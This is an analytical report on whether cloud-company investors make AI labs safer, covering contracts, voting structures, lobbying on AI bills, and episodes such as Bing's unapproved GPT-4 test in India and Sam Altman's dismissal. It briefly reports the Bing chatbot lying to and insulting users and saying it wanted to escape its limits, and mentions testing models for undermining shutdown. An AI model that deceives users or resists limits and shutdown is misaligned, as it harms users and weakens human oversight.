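Microsoft's investment may also have weakened a safety promise. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, under which it would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, and help the rival instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, made this clause his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, Amodei's notes show that he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. This is evidence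 against the claim that cloud investors make labs safer, but only weak evidence against cloud companies in particular, because almost any investor would object if a company could hand its resources to a competitor.

### Testing and security

Microsoft has a central team of professional red teamers who test its highest-risk AI systems before release by attacking them as a hostile user would, according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Its *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an alliance with 18 universities on six continents for outside testing. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff check the company's most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or undermining attempts to shut the model down. A young lab could hardly have paid for all of this by itself.

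These descriptions are Microsoft's own, and the framework covers Microsoft's models, not those of OpenAI or Anthropic. A lab may benefit more from a cloud company's data-centre security, since a thief who copied a model could run it without the lab's safeguards. But large cloud companies also attract the most capable attackers. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud and read senior American officials' email, and a government review found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

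### The test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had done this "well ahead of regulation" and that GPT-4 was among the models reviewed. As designed, the board matched the defenders' description of an experienced company adding a second check to a young lab's releases.

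In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The board had not approved the test. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) puts the number of users at a few thousand. Fortune (2023) reported that some of them seem to have used the troubled chatbot months before it became famous.

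The missing approval became public only in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described it to Roose. Kokotajlo said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first said that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said "more research" had shown that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had approved the trial only afterwards.

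OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relies on the same *New Yorker* investigation. That investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. If that account is correct, the investor was less careful than the lab about this test.

Campbell told the court that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but she thought the test mattered because OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". TechCrunch describes the incident as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, for a few days in November 2023.

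The test did little harm, but it is strong evidence against the claim that cloud investors make labs safer. Microsoft skipped a review it had helped design, and did so with its own product, where the risk to its reputation and its legal exposure should have made it most careful. Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, but Microsoft later confirmed the most important part.

### The public release of Bing

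Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the limits of a search engine and that it loved him. Other users reported that it insulted them and lied. Microsoft did not say that Bing was running on GPT-4 until OpenAI announced the model five weeks later, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4*.

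OpenAI had urged Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing. Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot's replies after complaints, then needed several months of work before people could hold long conversations with it again.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended public testing that month. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Users do find faults that testers miss, but users in India had already found some of these, and Microsoft released the product anyway. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised the company for not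 disclosing the Indian test at first, but acknowledged that Microsoft had long been a corporate leader in AI safety and ethics.

The release is evidence against the claim that concern for its reputation keeps a big company from launching products hastily. It supports the weaker claim that this concern makes a company fix visible faults quickly, which helps with a rude chatbot but does little about an accident that nobody can undo.

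Microsoft may have taken the risk because Bing had only a few percent of the search market, so the company had few users to lose and could win many from Google. Concern for its reputation probably makes a company careful with the products it already dominates and much less careful where it is trying to catch up, as was the case for nearly every AI product in 2023.

### Microsoft's code of conduct

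Microsoft has since promised more restraint. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. "We cannot just accelerate at all costs," he told Albergotti (2025) in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. He said Microsoft would put human control first, even if that made its models less capable.

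In September 2026, the company turned this promise into draft rules, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Its models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Any breach of the code would count as a failure, a rule that responds to the worry that a model may go to dangerous lengths to complete a task.

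Microsoft's code of conduct for AI models can have changed very little so far. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, it is a 37-page draft open for public comment, and Microsoft intends it to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond.

The code also leaves out most of the AI that Microsoft makes money from. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code binds the models Microsoft builds but not those it hosts for others. It therefore doesn't cover GPT or Claude. Microsoft also didn't lead the labs in publishing such a document, since Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude years earlier.

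The code doesn't yet show which view is right, because a company could write such a document either out of caution or to reassure customers while it sold more compute. If Microsoft delays or weakens a model in 2027 because of the code, and loses sales as a result, that would be evidence for the view that cloud investors make labs safer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

On 27 February 2026 the US government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", under a law meant for adversaries that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

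The next day Microsoft (2026) asked the court to accept a brief supporting Anthropic. Microsoft wanted the order temporarily halted for existing contracts. The department had given itself six months to replace Claude but its contractors no time, so Microsoft would immediately have to find and remove Anthropic's technology from the products it sells to the military. Microsoft added that the government had never publicly taken such a step against an American company, and that other companies would now have to plan for the same risk.

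Most of the brief is about these costs, but Microsoft also took a position on the dispute itself. It wrote that "AI should not be used to conduct domestic mass surveillance", or to put the country in a position where machines could start a war by themselves. The second limit is narrower than Anthropic's, because an autonomous weapon can kill people without starting a war.

Google and Amazon own far more of Anthropic than Microsoft does. According to The AI Report's *Major Tech Firms Back Anthropic in Lawsuit*, they confirmed that Anthropic's AI remained available to their commercial customers, which is more modest support than a court filing. More than 30 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed their own brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

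Microsoft's brief is consistent with both views but slightly favours the defenders' view. The company had sales to protect, and it told the court that the order affected it directly because it builds Anthropic's technology into its own products. In its statement of interest, Microsoft mentioned a "close business relationship" but not its investment. A company that cared only about those sales would have filed nearly the same brief, but it would have had less reason to include the passage on surveillance and war, which could annoy a very large customer. The episode also shows that a cloud investor's interest in selling can help a lab keep its safety limits, at least when a threat to the lab also threatens sales.

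### What the companies said about AI laws

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of what the industry would accept. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions before training them and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The cloud companies resisted the bill largely through trade groups. Chamber of Progress (2024), which Amazon and Google helped fund, wrote in March that it would "limit competition and slow innovation". CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition that wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. In August, NetChoice (2024) and others objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. CCIA (2024), a computer industry association, then published a coalition letter asking Newsom for a veto. Amazon and Google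 belonged to both NetChoice and CCIA. Members may not all agree with a trade group's letter, but those that strongly disagree can usually say so.

In its letter, CCIA made two complaints that bear directly on the defenders' argument. One was about "know your customer" requirements, which would have made companies that rent out large computing clusters check who was using them to train powerful models. That burden would have fallen on sellers of compute in particular. The other was about "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". If a cloud company is careful because it could lose assets in court, then campaigning against liability weakens its reason to be careful.

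R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* indicates that the labs disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk, whose lab xAI lacked the kind of cloud company backing that OpenAI had, supported it. An interest in selling compute can't fully explain the opposition, because Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, also fought the bill, saying it would hinder innovation and investment.

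Kokotajlo believed SB 1047 would have either prevented the test of Bing in India or led an employee to report it promptly, according to The Markup.

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, offers a cleaner comparison. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A California State Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among the supporters. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while CCIA, CalChamber and TechNet, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic therefore supported a safety law that its largest outside shareholders' trade groups resisted, which counts against the claim that cloud investors make labs safer. The companies might reply that any business operating in fifty states would prefer one federal law, as CalChamber had argued about SB 1047,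 but Anthropic sells in the same states and still supported the bill.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of it when the governor signed it in December 2025, but the cloud investors' own positions are less clear, so the act provides little evidence for either side. A member of the New York Assembly told Axios that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" in public and then paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The complaint applies to labs as well as their investors, and it is a reason to give more weight to the trade groups' letters than to a speech about human control.

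### Labs without a cloud shareholder

If cloud investors make labs safer, labs without them should be less careful on average. The Musk trial gave a little evidence about xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety, and that OpenAI replied that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he conceded under questioning that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI shares it. When OpenAI's lawyers pressed Campbell, she said that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

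Her answer gives the defenders only weak support. TechCrunch quotes her as calling it a "speculative opinion", and she had worked at only one of the two companies. The comparison has also become less clear-cut because SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

Wealth and a reputation to protect evidently do not lead every company to the same idea of caution. Meta has the advantages that defenders say cloud investors bring, but without an outside investor. It funds its AI research from its advertising business, so it can wait for returns, and it has a famous name and plenty of assets for a court to take. Yet for several years it published its Llama models for anyone to download. Supporters of open models value this, but nobody can recall a downloaded model once criminals are misusing it.

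Even if the labs with cloud shareholders were the safest, that would be weak evidence that the investors made them safer. If an expert ranked OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta by safety and ownership made no difference, the two with cloud shareholders, OpenAI and Anthropic, would still take the top two places by chance one time in six. The labs differ in many other ways, including their founders, customers and governance. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on SB 1047 despite both having cloud shareholders.

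A lab's carefulness may also attract cloud investors rather than result from their investment, since a cloud company that sells to banks and hospitals has good reason to invest in a lab that is already careful. Amodei was pressing for safety terms at OpenAI in 2019, and he and his colleagues founded Anthropic about two years before Google first bought shares in it, so Anthropic's interest in safety can't have come from its cloud investors, though they may have influenced it since.

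## Whether the cloud investors can influence the labs

Amazon might like Anthropic to buy twice as much compute, but this matters to the public only if Anthropic's managers act on it. Critics and defenders of the cloud companies both assume that the investors' wishes affect what the labs do. Shareholders usually influence a company by voting, but the cloud investors have almost no voting power at these labs. They may still have influence through the money, chips and customers they provide, and Microsoft may also have it through its licence to OpenAI's models.

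### Votes at Anthropic

The holders of two shares control who sits on Anthropic's board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds the single Class T share and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company formed by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Neither share has any claim on profits.

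Anthropic's trustees do not come from the cloud companies. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors and can also stop some company decisions, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026).

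Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic, which Delaware law generally entitles them to vote only on changes that would harm that class in particular. Ordinary voting rights would not give them much more influence. Together they own about 28% of Anthropic, so they would get roughly 28% of the 49.9% of votes that the founders don't hold, or 14% of the total.

Amazon can't gain votes by converting its shares, because they become voting stock only when an unrelated buyer acquires them. It could threaten to push down the price by selling a large block, but it would lose the most if the price fell.

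The founders' control may not be permanent. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no end date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, says that after the Class F share disappears, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace directors only slowly.

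Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. Under an earlier version of the company's charter, certain decisions listed in an unpublished agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. But Amazon and Google held non-voting preferred shares. Court papers that became public in 2025 showed that Google had no votes at Anthropic, no board seat and no right to send an observer.

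In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. People who work at Anthropic would then have final control. That protects the company from its investors but doesn't guarantee caution, because the founders and employees own a great deal of Anthropic stock themselves.

### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company and can remove any of them at any time. It owned about 26% of the company after the recapitalisation of October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft did. The foundation's safety committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that, on questions of safety and security, its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders'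 profit.

Microsoft has no say in choosing OpenAI's directors, but it has a licence to use OpenAI's technology. For years the licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board alone could decide when the company had built it. The board could therefore have kept OpenAI's most powerful systems from Microsoft. The companies have rewritten this arrangement several times.

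| Date | Computing | Microsoft's licence | Payments and AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Azure is OpenAI's exclusive cloud | Excludes AGI | OpenAI's board decides when it has built AGI |
| January 2025 | OpenAI may use other clouds for new capacity if Microsoft declines to supply it | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI | An expert panel must confirm AGI; OpenAI shares revenue until then |
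| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud | No longer exclusive | OpenAI shares revenue until 2030 whatever its technical progress, up to a cap |

*Main changes to the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI.*

OpenAI gained freedom to choose its suppliers and sales channels. In exchange, its board gave up the power to end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. The October 2025 terms require "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI, but the companies did not publish a definition.

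The April 2026 amendment also removed a possible conflict of interest, because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue no longer depends on the panel's decision about AGI. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have lost that share once the panel confirmed AGI, so it had a financial reason to hope the panel would say no.

A licence lets Microsoft put an OpenAI model in its own products, as it did with GPT-4 in Bing, so it does not need to persuade OpenAI to release the model. A promise by OpenAI to delay a model would therefore protect the public only if it also bound Microsoft.

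Microsoft's contracts have also affected OpenAI's larger plans. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to recapitalise, and the two negotiated for much of 2025 while billions of dollars from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the result. That year, OpenAI's roughly $3 billion agreement to buy Windsurf, whose AI coding tools competed with Microsoft's coding assistant, also fell through. Press reports partly blamed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which might have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's. Both cases show that a shareholder without a board seat could delay or obstruct important decisions, though neither was about safety.

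### Money released at milestones

Google promised Anthropic $40 billion in April 2026, but $30 billion of it was conditional. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie this money to revenue targets. Anthropic (2026) said that $15 billion of the funding round it announced in May came from earlier promises by hyperscalers. Amazon supplied $5 billion of this, so Google presumably supplied the other $10 billion. Google then bought $10 billion of shares at the listing. By the end of November, only about $10 billion of the conditional money was still to come.

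Zinner explains that Anthropic can ask for the remainder until December 2030. To receive it, Anthropic has to meet targets for revenue over the previous twelve months and conditions linked to some of its computing contracts with other companies. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements.

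These terms reward the growth that a seller of compute would want. Amazon's are the clearest example, because Anthropic gets more of Amazon's money as it uses more of Amazon's capacity. None of the conditions that Zinner and Rijo describe concerns safety, although an investor could release money when an outside tester had approved a model.

Missing a target would probably cost Anthropic less than the amount Google could withhold, because Google's money pays for shares that Anthropic could sell to someone else. Suppose Google's target were $60 billion of yearly revenue and Anthropic expected $64 billion. If Anthropic delayed a model and lost $5 billion of sales, it would miss the target by $1 billion and Google could withhold $10 billion. If Anthropic then had to sell the shares at 3% below the market price, the missed target would cost it about $300 million, on top of the lost sales.

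Losing the $25 billion that Google and Amazon could still provide would have hurt Anthropic more before its listing, when raising $10 billion could take months of private negotiation. Anthropic also has far more cash now. Its November share sale raised up to $119.5 billion before fees, on top of the $131.9 billion it already held. The $25 billion is about a tenth of that total.

OpenAI is probably easier to influence in this way, because it still spends more than it earns. Up to $35 billion of Amazon's promised investment in OpenAI depends on conditions. Amazon may therefore have more financial leverage over OpenAI than over Anthropic, even though it can own at most about 6% of OpenAI and its stake in Anthropic is more than twice as large.

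### Chips and the cost of leaving

A lab that disliked its cloud investor's demands could move to another cloud, but moving is expensive. FTC staff divided the obstacles to moving into contractual and technical ones.

The first technical obstacle to switching clouds is the chips. When FTC staff wrote their report in January 2025, customers could rent the AI chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft but could not buy them. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another. CUDA, the most widely used software for programming AI chips, works only on Nvidia's. A lab that had spent a year making its training fast on Amazon's Trainium chips would have to redo much of that work to leave Amazon. The staff also found plans for cloud companies and labs to design chips together, which could give the lab better chips but also make it harder for the lab to switch to another cloud.

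Anthropic has reduced this problem by using Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips. It has also arranged to get TPU capacity from several suppliers between 2028 and 2031, so it will be able to leave Google's data centres without giving up Google's chips.

Anthropic's minimum payment is the contractual obstacle to leaving Amazon. If Anthropic moved all its Amazon work elsewhere, it would still owe Amazon an average of $11 billion a year, based on Sean's figures.

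These contracts also protect the lab. If Anthropic delayed a model and Amazon retaliated by withholding promised capacity, Amazon would risk a serious breach of contract. Unless Amazon fixed the breach, Anthropic could leave without paying the rest of the contract. A supplier could more safely retaliate by refusing things the contract doesn't guarantee, such as extra capacity, early access to a new chip or a good price next time.

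Extra computing capacity is a valuable favour during a shortage. A lab whose product suddenly becomes popular may need another 200 megawatts within weeks, and the cloud company decides whether to offer that capacity to the lab, another customer or its own AI team. The cloud company would never have to threaten the lab to influence it, because the lab's managers would know that they might need help later.

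Anthropic depends on its suppliers more than they depend on its business. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's average minimum payments equal 4.1% of yearly revenue at Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon. The comparison leaves out the value of Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic, which gives both companies a strong reason not to harm it.

### Marketplaces and confidential information

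Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reports. The marketplaces collect this money before passing it on, so distribution gives the cloud companies direct influence over Anthropic's income. Anthropic's prospectus describes these companies as "distribution partners" as well as investors, customers and competitors.

This dependence grew quickly and may now have peaked. Marketplaces supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Their share was 48% in the first half of 2026, so the nine-month figure implies about 40% in the third quarter.

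A cloud company is unlikely to remove Claude from its marketplace. If it handled 15% of Anthropic's sales and half of the affected customers then bought from Anthropic directly, Anthropic would lose about 7.5% of its revenue. The cloud company would lose its fees and some compute sales, its stake in Anthropic would lose value, and some of its customers might leave for a competitor that still offered Claude. It could put pressure on Anthropic at less expense by recommending its own model first or giving its sales staff a smaller bonus for selling Claude. This pressure would be hard for outsiders to detect and might be hard for Anthropic to prove.

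The cloud companies also learn things about the labs that ordinary shareholders don't. FTC staff found that partnerships could give them information about a lab's development methods, finances, customer usage and revenue. Some partnerships may let the cloud company and the lab place engineers in each other's offices. The staff worried that a cloud company might use what it learned to build competing products.

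Sharing confidential information with a cloud investor could also discourage a lab from being cautious. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would probably have to tell Google that it needed fewer chips for customers during that time. Google could then plan a Gemini launch for the same months. Even if nobody at Google asked Anthropic to hurry, Anthropic's managers would know that a delay might help a competitor that had advance notice. Contracts can forbid this use of the information, but a lab would have difficulty checking that everyone complied.

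### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They did not consult Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had no board seat. Microsoft's executives learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. Talks failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

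By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had assured the signers of jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that day that Microsoft's customers did not need to worry if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the rights, the people and the computing power to continue the work.

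Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained. Microsoft then received an observer seat, which let it attend board meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

Microsoft's offer probably mattered because it made the employees' threat to leave believable. If 700 people had left for a new start-up, they would have had to raise money, wait for chips and rebuild models they no longer had a right to use. At Microsoft they could have continued almost immediately. The board could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but the company might have had hardly any staff left.

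Besides the offer, the board faced pressure from employees and other investors. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and they expected to sell some of their shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Other investors were lobbying for his return. The crisis shows that an investor with computing power, a licence and money for salaries can help overturn a board decision without having a vote. But Altman might have returned without Microsoft's help, so it doesn't show that Microsoft could have dismissed or reinstated a chief executive against the wishes of the staff.

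The board had not said it dismissed Altman for growing the company too quickly, and nobody asked it that week to release a particular model. But a board that knows its investor can hire the whole staff will hesitate to dismiss another chief executive, including one who takes too much risk.

A similar crisis would probably go differently at Anthropic. If the founders and employees can overrule the trust, staff who opposed a decision would have a formal way to fight it and would have less need for an investor's offer. Rijo reports that employees also lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor. Amazon and Google could still offer them jobs and computing power, but it is unclear whether either has a licence that would let a departing team keep working on Claude.

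### Three decisions by the British competition authority

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined whether these partnerships amounted to mergers. The lowest degree of control that British law recognises is "material influence", which means that a company can significantly affect another's commercial policy but not dictate it. Shares and votes count as evidence, and the CMA may also consider board seats, financing and dependence on a supplier. To review a deal, the CMA must also find either that the target has enough British turnover (£70 million at the time) or that the deal gives the companies a large enough share of a British market.

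The CMA decided in September 2024 that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British turnover was too small and the companies did not meet the market-share test. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence, although the decision is sometimes wrongly described as a finding that Amazon had none. Anthropic would easily pass the turnover test now. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, and if only 1% came from Britain, that would be roughly £250 million.

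In November 2024 the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and Anthropic remained free to buy computing power and sell its models elsewhere.

The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI took the longest, running from December 2023, shortly after Altman's return, to March 2025. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The partnership would count as a new merger only if Microsoft had since moved from influencing OpenAI's commercial policy to controlling it. The CMA decided that it had not, partly because OpenAI had just gained more freedom to use other clouds. It described Microsoft's position as "a high level of material influence" and warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

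The Microsoft decision is the best official evidence that a cloud investor can influence a lab without votes or a board seat, because the CMA could demand internal documents that outsiders had never seen. The Google decision shows that a large stake and a cloud contract don't automatically bring such influence. Microsoft also had an exclusive supply agreement and a licence, and for years it provided most of OpenAI's outside money.

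Both decisions concern commercial policy, which includes when to launch a product but not necessarily how to test it. Since those decisions, Anthropic has promised Google far larger payments and OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft, so the CMA might rank the two relationships differently today.

### How independent the labs have become

OpenAI bought nearly all its computing power from Microsoft in 2023. By 2026 it had signed contracts worth $730.4 billion with various suppliers, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That total counts contracts at face value, including sums that are only upper limits. Oracle's share is about 41%, and Microsoft's, at $250 billion, is 34%. Amazon's share appears to be about 19%, based on subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion from the $248 billion AIStockWire gives for Amazon's contracts with both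 labs.

A lab with several suppliers can more easily refuse a demand from any one of them. If Amazon insisted on an early release, Anthropic could give its next large order to Google. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all earn more when people use more AI, so even a lab that buys from all four has no supplier that would profit from a slowdown.

Some of the newer suppliers also finance the labs. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for Anthropic's chips. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. On the full amount, the higher rate would add $1.7 billion a year in interest. An ordinary lender might set similar terms, but the deal shows that Anthropic can depend less on cloud investors and still owe a great deal to its chip suppliers.

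The labs' disagreements with their investors are better evidence of the labs' independence than how much cash or how many suppliers they have. OpenAI wanted to use other clouds, and Microsoft gradually agreed. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 although its investors' trade groups opposed it. Microsoft did better when it held a contractual right or something that OpenAI's staff needed, as in the Windsurf deal, the recapitalisation and Altman's return. These are only a few cases, and they would not include disagreements that a lab lost in private.

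The public record contains no clear case of a cloud investor forcing a lab to release a model that the lab wanted to hold back. The investors may be unable to do this, or they may rarely need to because the labs already want to grow. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to speed up AI research, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Investors who wanted faster growth would have little to argue about with such a company, so their influence would become visible only if the lab tried to stop.

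### What the published contracts leave out

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its October filing, including the trust agreement, an investors' rights agreement and its financing agreements with Google and Amazon. But it blacked out the revenue targets in Google's agreement, the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's instalments and many prices. These numbers would show how long Anthropic could delay a model before losing access to the money. If Anthropic's revenue is twice the target, a six-month delay would probably make no difference, but if it is only 2% above the target, almost any delay would be risky.

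The redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic expects to meet the targets, or that it could manage without the money. American rules let a company omit such details only if it considers them both immaterial and private, so Anthropic evidently thought its shareholders didn't need to know the targets.

Even a complete prospectus might disclose little about Anthropic's relationships with Amazon and Google. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the sections on major shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting shares, so they leave out the companies with some of the largest economic interests in Anthropic.

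Less is public about OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. The companies have published summaries but not the full terms, which would show whether Microsoft may release a model before OpenAI does and who decides what counts as a safety guardrail. OpenAI will probably have to file some of these contracts when it lists its shares, though it may black out parts of them as Anthropic did.

Contracts can show only what an investor is allowed to do. To learn what investors have done, a regulator would need the messages between a lab and its cloud companies from a time when the lab delayed a model, the minutes of the lab's board, and records of who received scarce chips in the following months. If the lab then waited longer for capacity than customers with similar orders, that would be strong evidence of pressure. If several labs postponed models and their suppliers treated them as before, the critics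 would have to explain how the investors' preference for growth affects a lab's decisions. The FTC demanded such documents in 2024, but most of the current contracts were signed after it received the answers.

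## What a slowdown would cost the cloud investors

If Anthropic stopped growing for six months to make its models safer, it would still owe Amazon, Google and Microsoft about $17 billion for those months, whether or not it used their machines. If every lab stopped growing at once, some might be unable to pay, and the cloud companies would have trouble finding other customers for the chips. A cloud investor might therefore accept a pause at one lab but oppose a pause at all of them. The public would probably gain more from a general pause, because no competitor could take over the work.

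### How much of the backlog depends on two labs

Microsoft's backlog reached $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% from a year earlier, according to *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (Scott, 2026). In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion backlog at the time, or some $280 billion. If OpenAI has signed nothing large since, its share is now probably around 40%.

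Google's backlog is harder to determine. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results, gives it as 3.7 trillion, apparently in yuan, which would be a little over $500 billion.

| Cloud company | Backlog, September 2026 | OpenAI's commitment | Anthropic's minimum | Labs' share of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $250–280 billion | $44.9 billion | 44–48% |
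| Amazon | $578 billion | About $138 billion | $110.0 billion | About 43% |
| Google | A little over $500 billion | Not known | $121.3 billion | About 23%, for Anthropic alone |

*Approximate shares. They count most commitments at full value, although the labs have already used some of them.*

Microsoft expects to record only about 30% of its backlog, or $200 billion, as revenue in the next twelve months. At the September quarter's rate, OpenAI would supply $40 billion, at most a fifth of that. The backlog figures therefore exaggerate what Microsoft could lose in a short pause, but they are a better guide to what it could lose if OpenAI failed.

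### Money already spent or promised

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $172 billion on data centres and other equipment in the September quarter. Amazon spent $75.9 billion of this, according to a Chinese account of its earnings call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Amazon's (NASDAQ: AMZN) $578 Billion Backlog Anchors Bull Case*) and significantly more in 2027.

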